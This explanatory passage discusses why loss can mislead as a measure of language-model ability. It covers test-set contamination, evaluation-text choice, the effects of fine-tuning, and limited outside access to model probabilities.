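Test text that was in a model's training data makes the loss too low, much as leaked questions inflate a benchmark score. If a model has memorised 5% of the test tokens and predicts them almost perfectly, a true loss of 0.80 is measured as 0.76. A warning sign is a much lower loss on older public text than on similar text written after the model's training ended. Ivanov used only text newer than the training data of every model in the comparison. Private code such as OpenAI's is less likely to be in the training data, but a developer that trains on its own code still has to exclude the test files and any copies.

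The choice of text can favour some models. Ord objected that newer models train on more code, so their loss on code could fall faster than their general ability improves. Ivanov checked this with separate mixtures of code, web text and other material, and got much the same result with each. Results from single datasets agreed less well, so a tester should use several and be suspicious if the models' ranking changes between them. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so their values are not directly comparable. Kaplan's figures can only be used to compare how fast the two companies' losses are falling.

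Fine-tuning can make loss a poor measure of ability. When developers train a model to write useful replies, its loss on ordinary text can rise even as its answers improve. If its loss and benchmark scores both rise, loss is no longer a reliable way to judge that model. Testers can avoid this problem by measuring the base model, but the result then describes a different model from the one people use.

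Outsiders often can't measure loss, because they need the probability that a model gives to text they supply, and many companies don't reveal it or release their base models. Ivanov had to leave out every model without an available base version, and METR had to rely on the values OpenAI chose to publish. If both of our team's models were open, the team could compare their base versions in bits per byte on recent text from its users' field. That would be some evidence about which model is better, but the team would still need graded answers to find out that the new one is right 80% of the time.
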